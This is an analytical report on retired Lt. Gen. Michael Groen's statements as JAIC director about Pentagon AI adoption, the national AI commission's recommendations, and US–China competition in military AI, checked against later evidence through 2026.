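# Michael Groen on US–China competition in military AI

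## Who is Michael Groen, and how far did he agree with the national AI commission?

Michael S. Groen is a retired US Marine Corps lieutenant general. From October 2020 until 2022 he directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office responsible for speeding up the US military's use of artificial intelligence. In that post and since, he has often spoken about China, whose government aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and about the danger to US forces if they adopt AI too slowly. He gave one of his fullest statements at a Pentagon press briefing on 9 April 2021, alongside Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Work spoke for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent commission that Congress had created to advise on AI and national security. The two men agreed on a great deal, so it is easy to attribute one man's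 claims to the other.

Groen came to AI from intelligence work. He has master's degrees in electrical engineering and applied physics, planned intelligence for the 1st Marine Division during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and later directed intelligence for the Marine Corps and then for the Joint Staff. His last post before the JAIC was deputy chief of computer network operations at the National Security Agency, according to the biography in CSIS's *Enabling the 21st Century Operator* (2020). That branch gathers intelligence by getting into foreign networks. He took over the JAIC on 1 October 2020.

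That career shaped his argument. A month into the job, he told an audience at CSIS, a Washington think-tank, that staff officers in the field had combined intelligence, logistics and fire support by hand and briefed commanders from slides made the day before. The trade site Breaking Defense quoted him on the result: "we sent small units into very dangerous places, without access to current intel." So when Groen talks about military AI, he usually means getting information to a decision-maker sooner, and he pays much less attention to autonomous weapons.

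### The JAIC and "JAIC 2.0"

The Pentagon created the JAIC in June 2018 and placed it under the department's chief information officer. According to its website in January 2021, the center itself ran some large projects on problems shared by several services, and supported narrower projects run by a single service or agency. Its first products were low-stakes, such as a computer-vision tool for tracking wildfires, which the National Guard later took over. The center then began working on battlefield projects.

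Groen changed the plan within weeks of arriving. Under "JAIC 2.0", the center would still make some products, but its main work would now be helping the rest of the department adopt AI. FedScoop's *‘JAIC 2.0’ moves away from building products* reported that he wanted "a tide that raises all boats". He reasoned that one small office could not build AI for an organisation as large as the Department of Defense, so many more people had to take part. In April 2021 he said more bluntly that the original model had not been "transformational enough".

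The most concrete part of the new model was the Joint Common Foundation, a cloud platform where any unit could work with defence data and write AI software. According to MeriTalk, Groen told reporters in November 2020 that it would matter most to users without the infrastructure or expertise to do this alone. The center also prepared contracts designed for buying AI, which ordinary defence purchasing rules handle badly, partly because machine-learning systems keep changing after delivery. It gave advice too, and Groen told Breaking Defense that the first step was to help an office understand its own data by working out which decisions it wanted to improve, what information should drive them, and whether it had that information.

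Groen described the JAIC's staff as "archivists of best practice" who learned from one office and passed the lesson to the next. He also questioned whether this approach could change the whole Pentagon. Six months into JAIC 2.0, he said he sometimes lay awake and concluded that it was not moving fast enough.

### The commission and its military recommendations

Congress chartered the NSCAI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The commission had fifteen members, with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, as chair and Work as vice chair. Its final report, published on 1 March 2021, ran to 756 pages and made hundreds of recommendations for the whole of government.

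The Pentagon had known much of this for some time. The commission's executive director, Bajraktari, acknowledged in *Letter from the Executive Director* that departments had lent it civilian and military staff. Some of the main proposals were also a year old. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) lists a senior steering committee on emerging technology and a direct reporting line from the JAIC's director to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense among the recommendations made in the first quarter of 2020. The commission had also urged keeping the director's job a three-star post.

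On 9 April, Work summarised the military part, and Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contains his full presentation. Readers can check it against the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* and two news accounts of that report, one by Marine Corps Times (2021) and the other in GovCIO's *NSCAI Report*. The combatant commands in the last row are the joint headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a specialised field.

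| Subject | What Work told reporters | What the final report recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 target | Foundations for widespread use of AI in place across the federal government, and particularly in the Defense Department | Two goals for the Defense Department: the foundations in place, and a state of military AI readiness (NSCAI) |
| Steering committee | Three chairs: the Pentagon's deputy secretary, the Joint Chiefs' vice chairman and the second-in-command to the director of national intelligence | The same three chairs (GovCIO) |
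| Research money | About $8 billion a year for AI research and development | $8 billion a year by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion (Marine Corps Times) |
| Role of the JAIC | The department's "AI accelerator" | The same (Marine Corps Times) |
| Combatant commands | An AI "development team" at each, with staff deployed forward | An AI "delivery team" at each (Marine Corps Times) |

Work's account is accurate apart from two minor errors. He extended the 2025 target to the whole federal government, and he gave the deadline for setting AI readiness goals as the end of fiscal year 2021, which falls in September, instead of the end of 2021, as the commission had written.

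NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines an AI-ready department as one whose warfighters have basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software they need to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so two honest observers could disagree about whether the same force had met the target in 2025.

Work emphasized leadership most. The steering committee would find gaps in funding, clear bureaucratic obstacles and oversee a technology annex to the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document. He wanted the annex to rank technologies because the last such list had ten priorities, which in his view amounted to having none. He also asked for a fund to help small AI companies move from prototype to military contract, and for a corps of digital specialists modelled on the Army's medical corps. The program was part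 of a competition with China that he said was about values as well as technology.

### What Groen accepted

Sydney Freedberg of Breaking Defense put the obvious question to Groen. Which of the recommendations had a green light, which yellow and which red? Freedberg named three examples: the steering committee, the various targets and the strategy annex. (Rev's transcript puts this question under another reporter's name.)

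Groen said that many of the commission's recommendations were national ones in which defence would play only a part. He first put the number that defence would lead at about 40, then corrected it to "closer to a hundred". The Pentagon was already making significant progress on about half of these, perhaps slightly more, and his staff only needed to check that the existing work covered everything the commission had in mind. For another group, the Pentagon recognised the problem but had no plan yet, which he attributed to "limited bandwidth". The rest were ideas that his staff had not considered before and would have to study. He said of the recommendations, "I can't think of any that we don't agree with."

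This is strong support, and Groen singled out shared systems across the department, ethical foundations, and training, from short courses for coders up to the service academies. But he did not go through Freedberg's checklist item by item. He gave no verdict on the steering committee or the annex, and he did not mention the $8 billion. He was careful to say that he and his colleagues could only advocate for organising the department around AI, and that the department's own process would set the priorities. FedScoop's *Six months into JAIC 2.0, DOD still needs to move faster* similarly reported that the JAIC stood behind every recommendation but was taking a "hard look" at how to carry out some of them, and that Groen had not said which.

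His figures are also imprecise. At a March event with Katharina McFarland, one of the commissioners, he said that the Pentagon was "already working on two-thirds" of the defence recommendations, according to Breaking Defense's *Get US 'AI Ready' By 2025* (2021). In April he put the share at about half, but he was then describing progress "to a significant degree", a higher standard than "working on", so progress had probably not reversed. Both figures look like rough estimates. They are good evidence of his attitude but don't reliably show how much the Pentagon had done.

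The commission designed its recommendations to work together. Work told reporters that picking favourites would defeat the purpose, saying, "You have to do them all together". The department had begun on half of the recommendations and had no plan for some of the others, so by that standard it had not accepted the commission's program, even though the JAIC's director spoke warmly of it.

The two men also differed in temperament, though not in any stated policy. Work wanted leaders at the top to set the direction and reward offices that complied. He warned the rest, "If you do not follow the vector, you will be penalized." Groen was pleased to have "1,000 flowers blooming" across the services and said the JAIC did not act as a teacher to other offices. A FedScoop reporter noticed the difference and reminded Work that he had once wanted the JAIC to copy the Navy's nuclear reactor program under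 Admiral Hyman Rickover, a central office whose standards no one else could change. Work replied that two years on the commission had changed his mind and that he now backed its full package. That package still relied far more on authority from above than Groen's model did.

Groen also had little reason to object, since the commission wanted his office to have a higher rank and a larger role. His agreement was surely sincere, as he had been making similar arguments from his first weeks in the job. But agreement from the services would count for more, because the commission proposed to disrupt their budgets and habits.

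### What stood in the way of 2025

Groen was most independent of the commission when he talked about obstacles. At the March event with McFarland, he said the main one was the belief that "AI is some future thing". He wanted the people who run a process, such as artillery, to accept that the technology already existed and take charge of applying it. He also pointed to a culture in which each service builds its own systems, though he thought this was starting to change. The headline in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lt. Gen. Michael S. Groen* that month summed up his view as "Culture and Process Biggest Barriers". In the article, the reporter paraphrases him as saying that the Pentagon needs to get out of its own way.

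At two events, Groen gave the example of an Air Force base that needed data from the Navy. Someone might have to copy the data to a hard drive and fly it there, because the networks did not connect. "That's unacceptable," he said, according to GovCIO's *How to Keep US Competitive in AI for National Security*. He explained that the Pentagon had deliberately built itself in separate compartments and that it bought technology through large programs, which does not suit software. Adamczyk (2021), in *US military must accelerate use of artificial intelligence, JAIC chief says*, reports that Groen told a defence industry conference that "we're going to fail" without an integrated enterprise.

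The commission ranked the obstacles differently from Groen. Its executive summary calls the shortage of digital talent the greatest impediment to being AI-ready by 2025. The two positions are fairly close, because the commission also complained of an "Industrial Age mentality" in the department and Groen fully agreed about training. But they suggest different first steps. Fixing a talent shortage requires recruitment and new schools, including the digital service academy that the commission proposed. Groen's account suggests connecting networks and persuading commanders, which would still be necessary if the Pentagon hired every engineer it wanted.

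Groen's position on funding is less clear. The GovCIO article attributes to both Groen and Bajraktari a warning that the United States could lose its edge unless annual AI spending doubled each year until 2025. But only Bajraktari goes on to press for funding in the article, and Groen's quotes are all about integration.

### What became of the recommendations

The clearest success was the JAIC's promotion, which Congress wrote into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, before the final report came out. By the April briefing, Groen's office reported to the deputy secretary. According to Marine Corps Times, the same law set up a group similar to the proposed steering committee. Work evidently did not think this was enough, since he still presented the committee as the next step in April.

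In June 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would send data and AI teams to the combatant commands to work alongside military staff, try out data-driven methods and look for obstacles to using them. This was close to the commission's proposal, though the commission had wanted each command to designate its own team. Progress on networks was slower. The commission had called for the design of a joint warfighting network by the end of 2021. In February 2024 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced a "minimum viable" version of the Pentagon's system for sharing data across the services.

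In February 2022 the Pentagon began to fold the JAIC, the department's accelerator for AI, into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, reported that David Spirk, the departing chief data officer, had made clear that the new office would replace the JAIC. The merger was complete on 1 June, thirteen days after Groen retired. It can be read as a defeat for the commission, which had built its plan around the JAIC, or as the same idea on a larger scale, since the new office combined AI with data and digital services. The second reading fits Groen's argument better, because he had said all along that AI depended on data and networks. The new office lacked steady leadership, with four people in turn having headed it by January 2026.

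The record is thinnest on funding. Federal spending on civilian AI research fell far short of the commission's target. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts it at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, against a goal of $16 billion. That figure excludes defence, so it cannot show whether the Pentagon reached its $8 billion target.

The obstacles Groen had named outlasted his time in office. In October 2021, weeks after the Air Force's first chief software officer resigned in frustration, Groen conceded that the culture had to change but said faster development was already on the way, according to Defense One's *Pentagon AI Chief Responds to USAF Software Leader Who Quit in Frustration* (2021). The following June, after Groen had retired and the JAIC had ceased to exist, Government Executive's *This is How 'Cultural Artifacts' Impede the Defense Department's Ability*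 (2022) still described culture and budgeting as the largest barriers to widespread use of AI.

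## Did Groen say the United States was losing to China?

Groen warned that the Pentagon was running out of time, which is different from saying that China was ahead. When a reporter asked him how far behind China was, he declined to answer. According to one headline, he called China "danger close" in the AI race, while according to another outlet, he denied any danger of falling behind. Neither summary matches his quoted words very well.

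### The 2030 deadline

In March 2021 Groen told a defence industry conference that China aimed "to be dominant in the AI space in 2030". He added that Pentagon budget staff were already building five-year spending plans that ran to 2027. "You know, to a Marine, that's danger close," he said, according to Defense One's *China Is ‘Danger Close’ to US in AI Race*.

"Danger close" is an artillery term. An observer calling for fire adds it when friendly troops are near enough to the target to be hurt by their own side's shells, traditionally within about 600 metres for US guns. The gunners still fire, but with extra care. Groen was talking about two dates, 2027 and 2030, but the headline applied the phrase to China, as though he had said that China had nearly caught up.

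Three years seemed short to Groen because the Pentagon moves money slowly. It was then preparing its spending plan for 2023 to 2027, so even a program included in the plan would have to wait for funds. Groen later complained that an official might promise to put software into a future budget when the money was two years away, which was too slow to keep up with software. At an Atlantic Council event, he also compared the Pentagon's plan with China's current five-year plan and said the dates "maybe uncomfortably, maybe comfortably, overlap to quite a degree", according to CyberScoop's *Head of DOD artificial intelligence command warns Pentagon must improve*. One weakness in the argument is that the Pentagon revises its plan every year, and 2027 was never a final deadline. Also, 2030 was China's own target, not an estimate of when it would get there.

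Groen also described China's target more strongly than China had. At the April briefing he spoke of a "declared and often repeated intent to be globally dominant in AI by 2030". The declaration is a plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017, which Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated into English in *Full Translation*. Its goals for 2030 are for Chinese AI to reach "world-leading levels" and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center". The plan also refers to "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", so Groen did not invent the ambition. But a country can lead a field without dominating it. Most of the plan's 2030 goals concern industry and society, with national defence as one use among several.

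The plan also acknowledges that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips, and that its supply of top talent was "far from meeting demand". Work told reporters in April that a country hoping to lead by 2030 must know that it doesn't lead yet.

### The $16 trillion forecast

In April, Groen cited the 2030 goal alongside forecasts of "a $16 trillion AI economy in the next 10 years", with GDP gains as high as 26% for China and 15% for the United States. He named no source, but the numbers match *Sizing the prize*, a forecast by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to world GDP in 2030, raising it 14% above what it would otherwise be. China's GDP would be 26.1% higher and North America's 14.5% higher.

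The $16 trillion is extra output across the whole economy in a single year, not the size of an AI market, although Groen also used the word "market". A factory that cut its costs with AI would count towards it even if it spent very little on AI. PwC expected more than half of the total, $9.1 trillion, to come from consumers buying better or more personalised products. The smaller percentage covers North America, not just the United States. PwC described its results as "not growth prediction" because it had compared a world with AI to a baseline of steady growth and left out shocks such as financial crises and changes in trade policy.

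The gap between 26% and 15% doesn't mean that China was winning, either. PwC gave China the larger gain partly because manufacturing makes up so much of its economy and partly because more of its profits are reinvested. It expected North America to gain faster at first and every region to benefit. Groen argued that military strength should keep up with economic strength, and small errors in the figures don't much weaken that argument. But PwC studied commercial sectors, so its forecast doesn't show which country has the better military AI.

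### "Our own obsolescence"

Groen worried most about the state of his own department. "The biggest competitive threat is our own obsolescence," he said in a keynote on 30 March 2021. Chelednik (2021), in *Lt. Gen. Michael Groen Says DOD Must Avoid AI Obsolescence*, quotes him as saying that he could walk into the Pentagon parking lot, turn on his iPhone and get whatever service he wanted, but could do none of that on a defence network. He added that in future wars, small forces would beat big ones and fast forces would beat slow ones.

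Groen's complaint about hard drives was part of the same argument. At the "danger close" conference he called flying them to remote bases "a symptom that we're not where we need to be". Later that year he again complained about briefings assembled by hand. Federal News Network's *JAIC driving more AI capabilities to where DoD needs them* quotes him on rooms full of airmen behind monitors with "nine chat rooms open", each person watching one set of data from one system. A force that works this way will be slow against any modern opponent, and Groen mentioned the Russians as well as the Chinese.

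He did not think better algorithms alone would fix the problem. "Amateurs talk about applications and professionals talk about architectures and networks," he said in April. A reporter at that briefing asked how AI might have helped in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden. Groen would not discuss the raid itself, but he worked backwards from the target of any operation through the positions of friendly forces and civilians, the weather, helicopter maintenance and supply, to the Pentagon's financial records. AI could help at each step, but only if the data could flow. For this reason he feared that the armed forces would fail, even though he believed the United States had the best AI research.

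Much of Groen's urgency still came from concern about China. In April he said the Chinese were "surging forward in their capability". When he admitted doubts about the pace of JAIC 2.0, he said "the hot breath on the back of our necks" kept his staff working.

### Who was ahead in 2021?

A reporter from *National Defense* asked Groen whether he agreed with Schmidt, the commission's chair, that China was about two years behind. Groen replied that measuring advantage in AI was "a very difficult undertaking", according to Rev's transcript. He credited the United States with unsurpassed universities and inventive small companies, and China with "the organizational efficiency of autocracy". He came closest to calling the United States weaker when he said it needed more organisational efficiency of its own to "keep pace with a bigger machine".

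Work, rather than Groen, compared the two countries systematically. Earlier in the briefing, Work had said that China was a little ahead in fielding AI applications at scale, and a reporter took this to mean that China was "way ahead" in general. Work immediately replied that the commission did not believe China was ahead. He said it had reached that view by dividing AI strength into six layers, which it called the AI stack.

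| Layer | Who led, according to Work | His explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | United States | It attracts the best people, but poor immigration policy could lose them |
| Hardware | United States | The lead would vanish if China seized Taiwan and its chip factories |
| Algorithms | United States | China could catch up within five to ten years |
| Data | China | It has a lot of data and fewer privacy restrictions |
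| Applications | China | The Chinese are "very good at that" |
| Integration | China | It has a coherent strategy for bringing the whole stack together |

Although each country led in three layers, Work gave the American layers more weight and concluded that the United States was ahead overall. Some of the leads were tiny. In a similar breakdown the month before, Bajraktari gave the United States "a very slim lead" in algorithms and put China only just ahead in applications, according to GovCIO's summary.

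The weighting is debatable. Breaking Defense said America's advantages lay in the more fundamental layers, yet it ranked data, where China led, as the second most fundamental layer. Work's verdict on integration is also less alarming than it sounds. He judged China ahead in that layer because it had a national strategy. Groen's complaints about integration were about networks, and having a national strategy doesn't show that Chinese military networks share information any better than the Pentagon's.

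Groen said he would "echo" Work, so he presumably accepted the scorecard in outline. But the scores came from Work and the commission, and Groen did not give his own layer-by-layer comparison at the briefing. The commission's vocabulary is still in use, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control the AI stack.

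### Mulchandani, Chaillan and Groen's reply

Two other Pentagon technologists were much more definite. Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's acting director before Groen, told reporters in July 2020 that the United States led in the most important military uses of AI. He rejected a single ranking, saying that leadership in military AI is "inherently application specific and context specific" (The Washington Times, 2020). He accepted that China had the most advanced facial recognition for surveillance and text analysis for censorship, but he did not count these as American failures, because the United States had chosen not to build such systems.

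Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's software chief, took the opposite view in October 2021. He told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal". The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021) quoted the interview to dispute it.

Groen answered Chaillan in public that month. He told a conference in Georgia that nobody could match the US military in "the amount of tactical innovation" with AI. China had a massive advantage in data about its own citizens, but he said this was not a battlefield advantage. Defense One quoted him as saying, "I honestly don't think we are beholden to anybody here."

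Groen returned to Chaillan's criticism in the Federal News Network interview. In a summary line at the top, the outlet wrote that Groen said the military "is not in danger of falling behind", but that phrase does not appear in any of his quotes. His quoted remarks were more guarded. He said that the work was hard, that there was "lots of bureaucratic inertia", and that some people got frustrated and gave up. For him, the real measure of competitiveness was "do we have the guts to stick it out", and he thought the department was "on a really good path".

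Groen sounded more cheerful in October than he had in the spring. In March and April he was trying to get defence officials to change their habits, while in October he was defending those who had stayed against someone who had left. The two positions are consistent if the US military had plenty of local innovation but could not yet connect it, which is what he usually said. Even so, his "no one" comparison was bold, because six months earlier he had said that advantage was very hard to measure, and the remarks Defense One quotes contain no evidence for the comparison.

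He held much the same position after he retired. In November 2024 he wrote an op-ed about protecting American AI laboratories from Chinese espionage. The Atlantic Council, where he was a non-resident fellow, summarised it in *Michael Groen writes an op-ed about securing AI labs* (2024) as a call to protect a "razor-thin advantage", though the phrase may be the council's own. Shortly before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, he gave the interview published as The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*. "I'm not concerned about the technical stuff," he said. He worried about whether the military services would stop behaving like tribes, which he called "the difference between success and failure" in relation to China. He also thought China's forces lacked mature command and control, but warned Americans against overconfidence.

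### What later evidence shows

The best evidence about the years when Groen was giving these warnings comes from Chinese defence experts. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, focusing on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Twenty of the 59 came from authors affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and another 16 from engineers and researchers in the defence industry. Many of these writers feared that the PLA was behind the US military. They worried about sensors, collecting and managing military data, and keeping communications working in a major war. They also criticised how the PLA tests and evaluates whether systems work as intended where they will be used.

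Several of these complaints resemble Groen's. Chinese authors were telling their own readers that the PLA had trouble with data while he was telling American audiences that the Pentagon could not move its data around. This counts against the idea that an efficient China was pulling away from a clumsy United States, but it doesn't prove that the PLA was behind. Bresnick cautions that the articles record perceptions, and that even authors inside the PLA may not have known about its latest systems. Censorship could also have removed the harshest criticism. Bresnick treated recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. That seems reasonable where open criticism can damage a career, but it may make the problems look larger than the authors thought they were.

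The Pentagon's own assessment of AI models is less favorable to the United States. Its annual report on Chinese military power, released in December 2025, found that Chinese progress on large language models in 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) also quotes the report as saying that military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving technology and talent between civilian firms and the armed forces, gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate recent private sector AI breakthroughs into military systems". That falls well short of saying the PLA has working systems. Chips also remain a constraint. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the same report found that US export restrictions had held back China's AI industry, but that smugglers had probably supplied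 American chips to companies including DeepSeek and Huawei.

Reporting from 2026 still describes the PLA as behind overall. In Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University says that Chinese academics admit in openly published work that the country "cannot currently close the overall gap" in military AI. Bresnick studied the same kind of writing, so the two sources are not fully independent. The American lead is clearer in practical experience. Malcolm Davis, an Australian defence analyst, told Defense News that the United States and Israel were using AI to identify targets and plan missions in the Iran war. Most PLA personnel have no battlefield experience, which Bresnick gave as one reason its leaders value AI that helps with decisions.

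Drone swarms may be an exception. Defense News cites a Taiwan-based analyst who thinks China may have overtaken the United States in AI for swarms. In January 2026 a PLA institution tested a swarm, and Chinese state television showed one soldier supervising about 200 drones. But the government chose what to broadcast, and a televised test doesn't show how the swarm would perform under jamming or enemy fire. This evidence makes a Chinese lead plausible but doesn't establish it.

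The quality of a country's AI models is also a poor guide to what its armed forces can do with them. Rivals can use the same models. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence purposes. The best model may also not be necessary. An expert in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to operational data and command systems. Groen had been saying something similar since 2020.

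According to the same article, China could put its technology sector to work for its military tomorrow, while the United States "has to pass a bill first". This is an exaggeration, since the Pentagon had already launched GenAI.mil in December 2025. The platform offers commercial AI models to millions of its staff, though DefenseScoop reported mixed reviews from users. In Groen's terms, however, a chatbot is an application and doesn't connect an Air Force base to the Navy's data.

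## How does Groen contrast democratic and authoritarian uses of AI?

At the April 2021 briefing, Groen described AI as "a point of competition between autocracies and democracies". He argued that China used it for repression at home and sold dangerous systems abroad, while American ethical rules produced systems that commanders would trust. He also thought autocracies were better organised and democracies more inventive. Work, rather than Groen, used the phrase "values competition" when presenting the commission's findings. He applied the idea to Huawei's 5G networks, which he said helped other governments watch their own people.

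### Surveillance, civilian technology and arms exports

Groen spoke of "population surveillance, minority oppression" under Communist Party rule, and the evidence for this is strong. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police used in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The app fed a predictive policing system that flagged people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding their own front door.

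However, both men then described American uses of AI that also involve watching populations. When the reporter asked about the bin Laden raid, Work said that AI could search "enormous amounts of social media data" and predict how Muslims would react to the killing. Groen talked about modelling "threatening behavior" and understanding human populations, according to Rev's transcript. These methods overlap with the ones they condemned. The uses differ in whom the state watches, what it does to them, and whether a court, a legislature or a newspaper can stop it.

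Groen complained that, under military-civil fusion, Chinese inventions passed from technology campuses and state-owned firms into the PLA without accountability or transparency. He wanted the Pentagon to use commercial technology too, and was pleased that so much of it existed "right across the street". The contrast therefore depends on whether companies can refuse. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, supports Groen in The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*. He says American agencies can ask a company for help but need a lengthy legal process to compel it, whereas a minor Chinese official can give a company orders and have people jailed.

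The charge of no transparency is weaker. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) links to a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Outsiders can learn a good deal from these documents about what the PLA wants to buy, but not how it uses the systems or whether anyone outside the party can object.

Groen criticized China most severely for its exports, saying it was sending autonomous systems into "very dangerous small brush fire wars" with "no ethical baseline, no sets of controls, no transparency". He did not name a system, a buyer or a war. Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, had given a similar warning in November 2019, when he said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones that they advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes.

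Groen was right that China sold armed drones into brutal conflicts, but "autonomous" overstates what most of them did there. The best-known Chinese armed drones in the wars of those years, including Libya's and Yemen's, were the Wing Loong and the CH-4. They can fly a route on autopilot, but a crew on the ground chooses the target and fires. The Chinese company Ziyan marketed its Blowfish, a small armed helicopter drone, as able to carry out missions autonomously. That is closer to Groen's description, but advertising is poor evidence of what a weapon does in combat.

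"No sets of controls" was also too strong, because China had joined the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2020. The treaty forbids states from transferring arms that they know the buyer will use for genocide or attacks on civilians. The United States had announced a year earlier that it would not ratify the treaty. Joining a treaty doesn't prove that a government obeys it, though, and China reveals little about how it vets buyers.

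China has also taken public positions on military AI, though they commit it to very little. In 2018 it told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that hardly any real system would qualify. One criterion was that nobody could switch the weapon off. In December 2021, after Groen's briefing, China submitted a paper calling for human control over weapons. It endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document from the next summit, in Seoul. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the final declaration. In 2021, Defense One compared the two countries more carefully than Groen did, describing the Pentagon's guidelines as more detailed and restrictive than any list China's military had made public.

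### From ethics to trust

Groen thought ethics was useful as well as right. At the defence industry conference in March 2021, he rejected suggestions that ethical rules were slowing the Pentagon down. "From an ethical baseline comes trust in AI systems," he said. He reasoned that the department must test its systems to meet ethical principles, and that testing shows whether they work where the military will use them and alongside other equipment. Commanders then have grounds to trust the systems, and without that trust, he said, AI "won't be used".

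The ethical baseline was a set of five principles that Esper had adopted in February 2020.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain answerable for developing, deploying and using AI |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and others can audit its data sources, design and documentation |
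| Reliable | Each system has defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off |

In June 2021, Groen said that the services led most AI work for specific weapons and other systems, while the JAIC concentrated on helping commanders make decisions. The JAIC was also responsible for making sure the services kept to ethical standards, according to Defense Daily.

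The principles lead directly to testing, because the fourth explicitly requires it. The third also affected practice. Alka Patel, the JAIC's chief of responsible AI, told Defense One that her office was recording how it collected its data, where the data came from and what it was for. Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government, explained why such records matter in combat. Commercial algorithms tend to learn from balanced sets of examples, such as cats and dogs, but a military system may have to find a missile launcher of which the enemy has only one or two. He warned that biased data could make an algorithm fail and lead troops to abandon a tool that might have been decisive.

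Rodriguez's argument is the best support for Groen's chain, because Rodriguez treats fairness and accuracy as part of the same engineering problem. There is less evidence that the whole chain works in practice. Officials from the JAIC and three intelligence bodies agreed with Groen that attention to ethics was a key to adoption, but their job was to promote responsible adoption. Neither Groen nor these officials compared how often units use well-tested and poorly tested tools, which would be a better test.

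Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, found that the Pentagon lacked tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms would be. She saw this as a danger to military effectiveness and to compliance with the law of war. If testers can't predict how a system will behave in a new place, a commander who relies on their results may trust the system too much.

Excessive trust in the decision aids Groen favoured is as serious a problem as the lack of trust he worried about. Annett and Giordano (2026) examine such systems in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), they argue that AI on military networks now helps determine "which data are viable and valuable" before a commander sees any options. A commander who relies on such a system may not notice what it has left out. Annett and Giordano call for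 doctrine that keeps commanders accountable.

This reasoning also applies to authoritarian militaries. A PLA officer has good reason to distrust an untested system too, and some of the Chinese experts Bresnick studied were already complaining about the PLA's testing. Ethical principles would give the United States an advantage only if they made it test more thoroughly than China does. That was plausible in 2021, but it depended on the Pentagon continuing to prioritize testing.

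By 2026 the Pentagon was putting much more emphasis on speed. Annett and Giordano report that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thought the department had used too little AI and wanted to adopt it rapidly throughout the department. The department planned to put commercial models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks. In the AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than using AI that does not reliably behave as its users intend (imperfect alignment). He also wanted contracts to allow any lawful use of the models the department bought.

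These instructions fit poorly with Groen's argument, though they don't in themselves repeal the five principles. He had said the department would get commanders to use AI by testing it carefully, whereas the 2026 strategy prioritizes adoption even at greater risk. "Any lawful use" is also a looser standard than the principles, which call for steps against bias and a way to switch a system off even when no law requires them.

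Ethical restraint may have another benefit that is missing from Groen's argument. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the Western alliance has based its strength on moral legitimacy and shared values for eighty years. On that view, restraint would be valuable even if it didn't speed up adoption, because it helps the United States keep allies and influence other countries.

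Groen still discusses guiding new technology with human judgment and values, according to the notes to a November 2026 podcast, Groen and Sampson's *What Intelligence Owes Marines in the Fight*. The notes don't mention China, but they describe how analysis of an unfinished highway persuaded General Jim Mattis to change the 1st Marine Division's plan for invading Iraq in 2003. Groen traces the trust behind that decision to his earlier work. Mattis could judge analysts by their record, but a commander using a newly installed model may have no such record, so Groen was right to think that trust had to come partly from testing.

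### Efficiency against innovation

In 2021 Groen simplified the US–China contest to "organizational efficiency versus innovation". He thought Chinese leaders saw their system's efficiency as an advantage, and he wanted the United States to match it. After he retired, The Cipher Brief (2022) announced an event with him by warning, in the outlet's words rather than his, that there would be "no victory" over China unless the United States organised as well as it innovated.

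In the interview published in January 2025, he focused more on the weaknesses of autocracy. He accepted that Chinese universities were producing plenty of AI experts and papers. But AI depends on data moving between seemingly unrelated industries, and he argued that "information flow in a closed information society is inherently impaired". He said people could not innovate quickly if they always had to check whether "the party guy" agreed. He no longer stressed the efficiency that had worried him in 2021, although his advice to the US military had hardly changed.

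The two views are compatible because a government that can direct money and companies towards a goal may still discourage junior officers from reporting bad news or trying something new. It would then be good at building AI systems but worse at using them in a war, where plans fail quickly. Groen made roughly this distinction when he said that China's "cultural inhibitions" affected how well it applied the technology.

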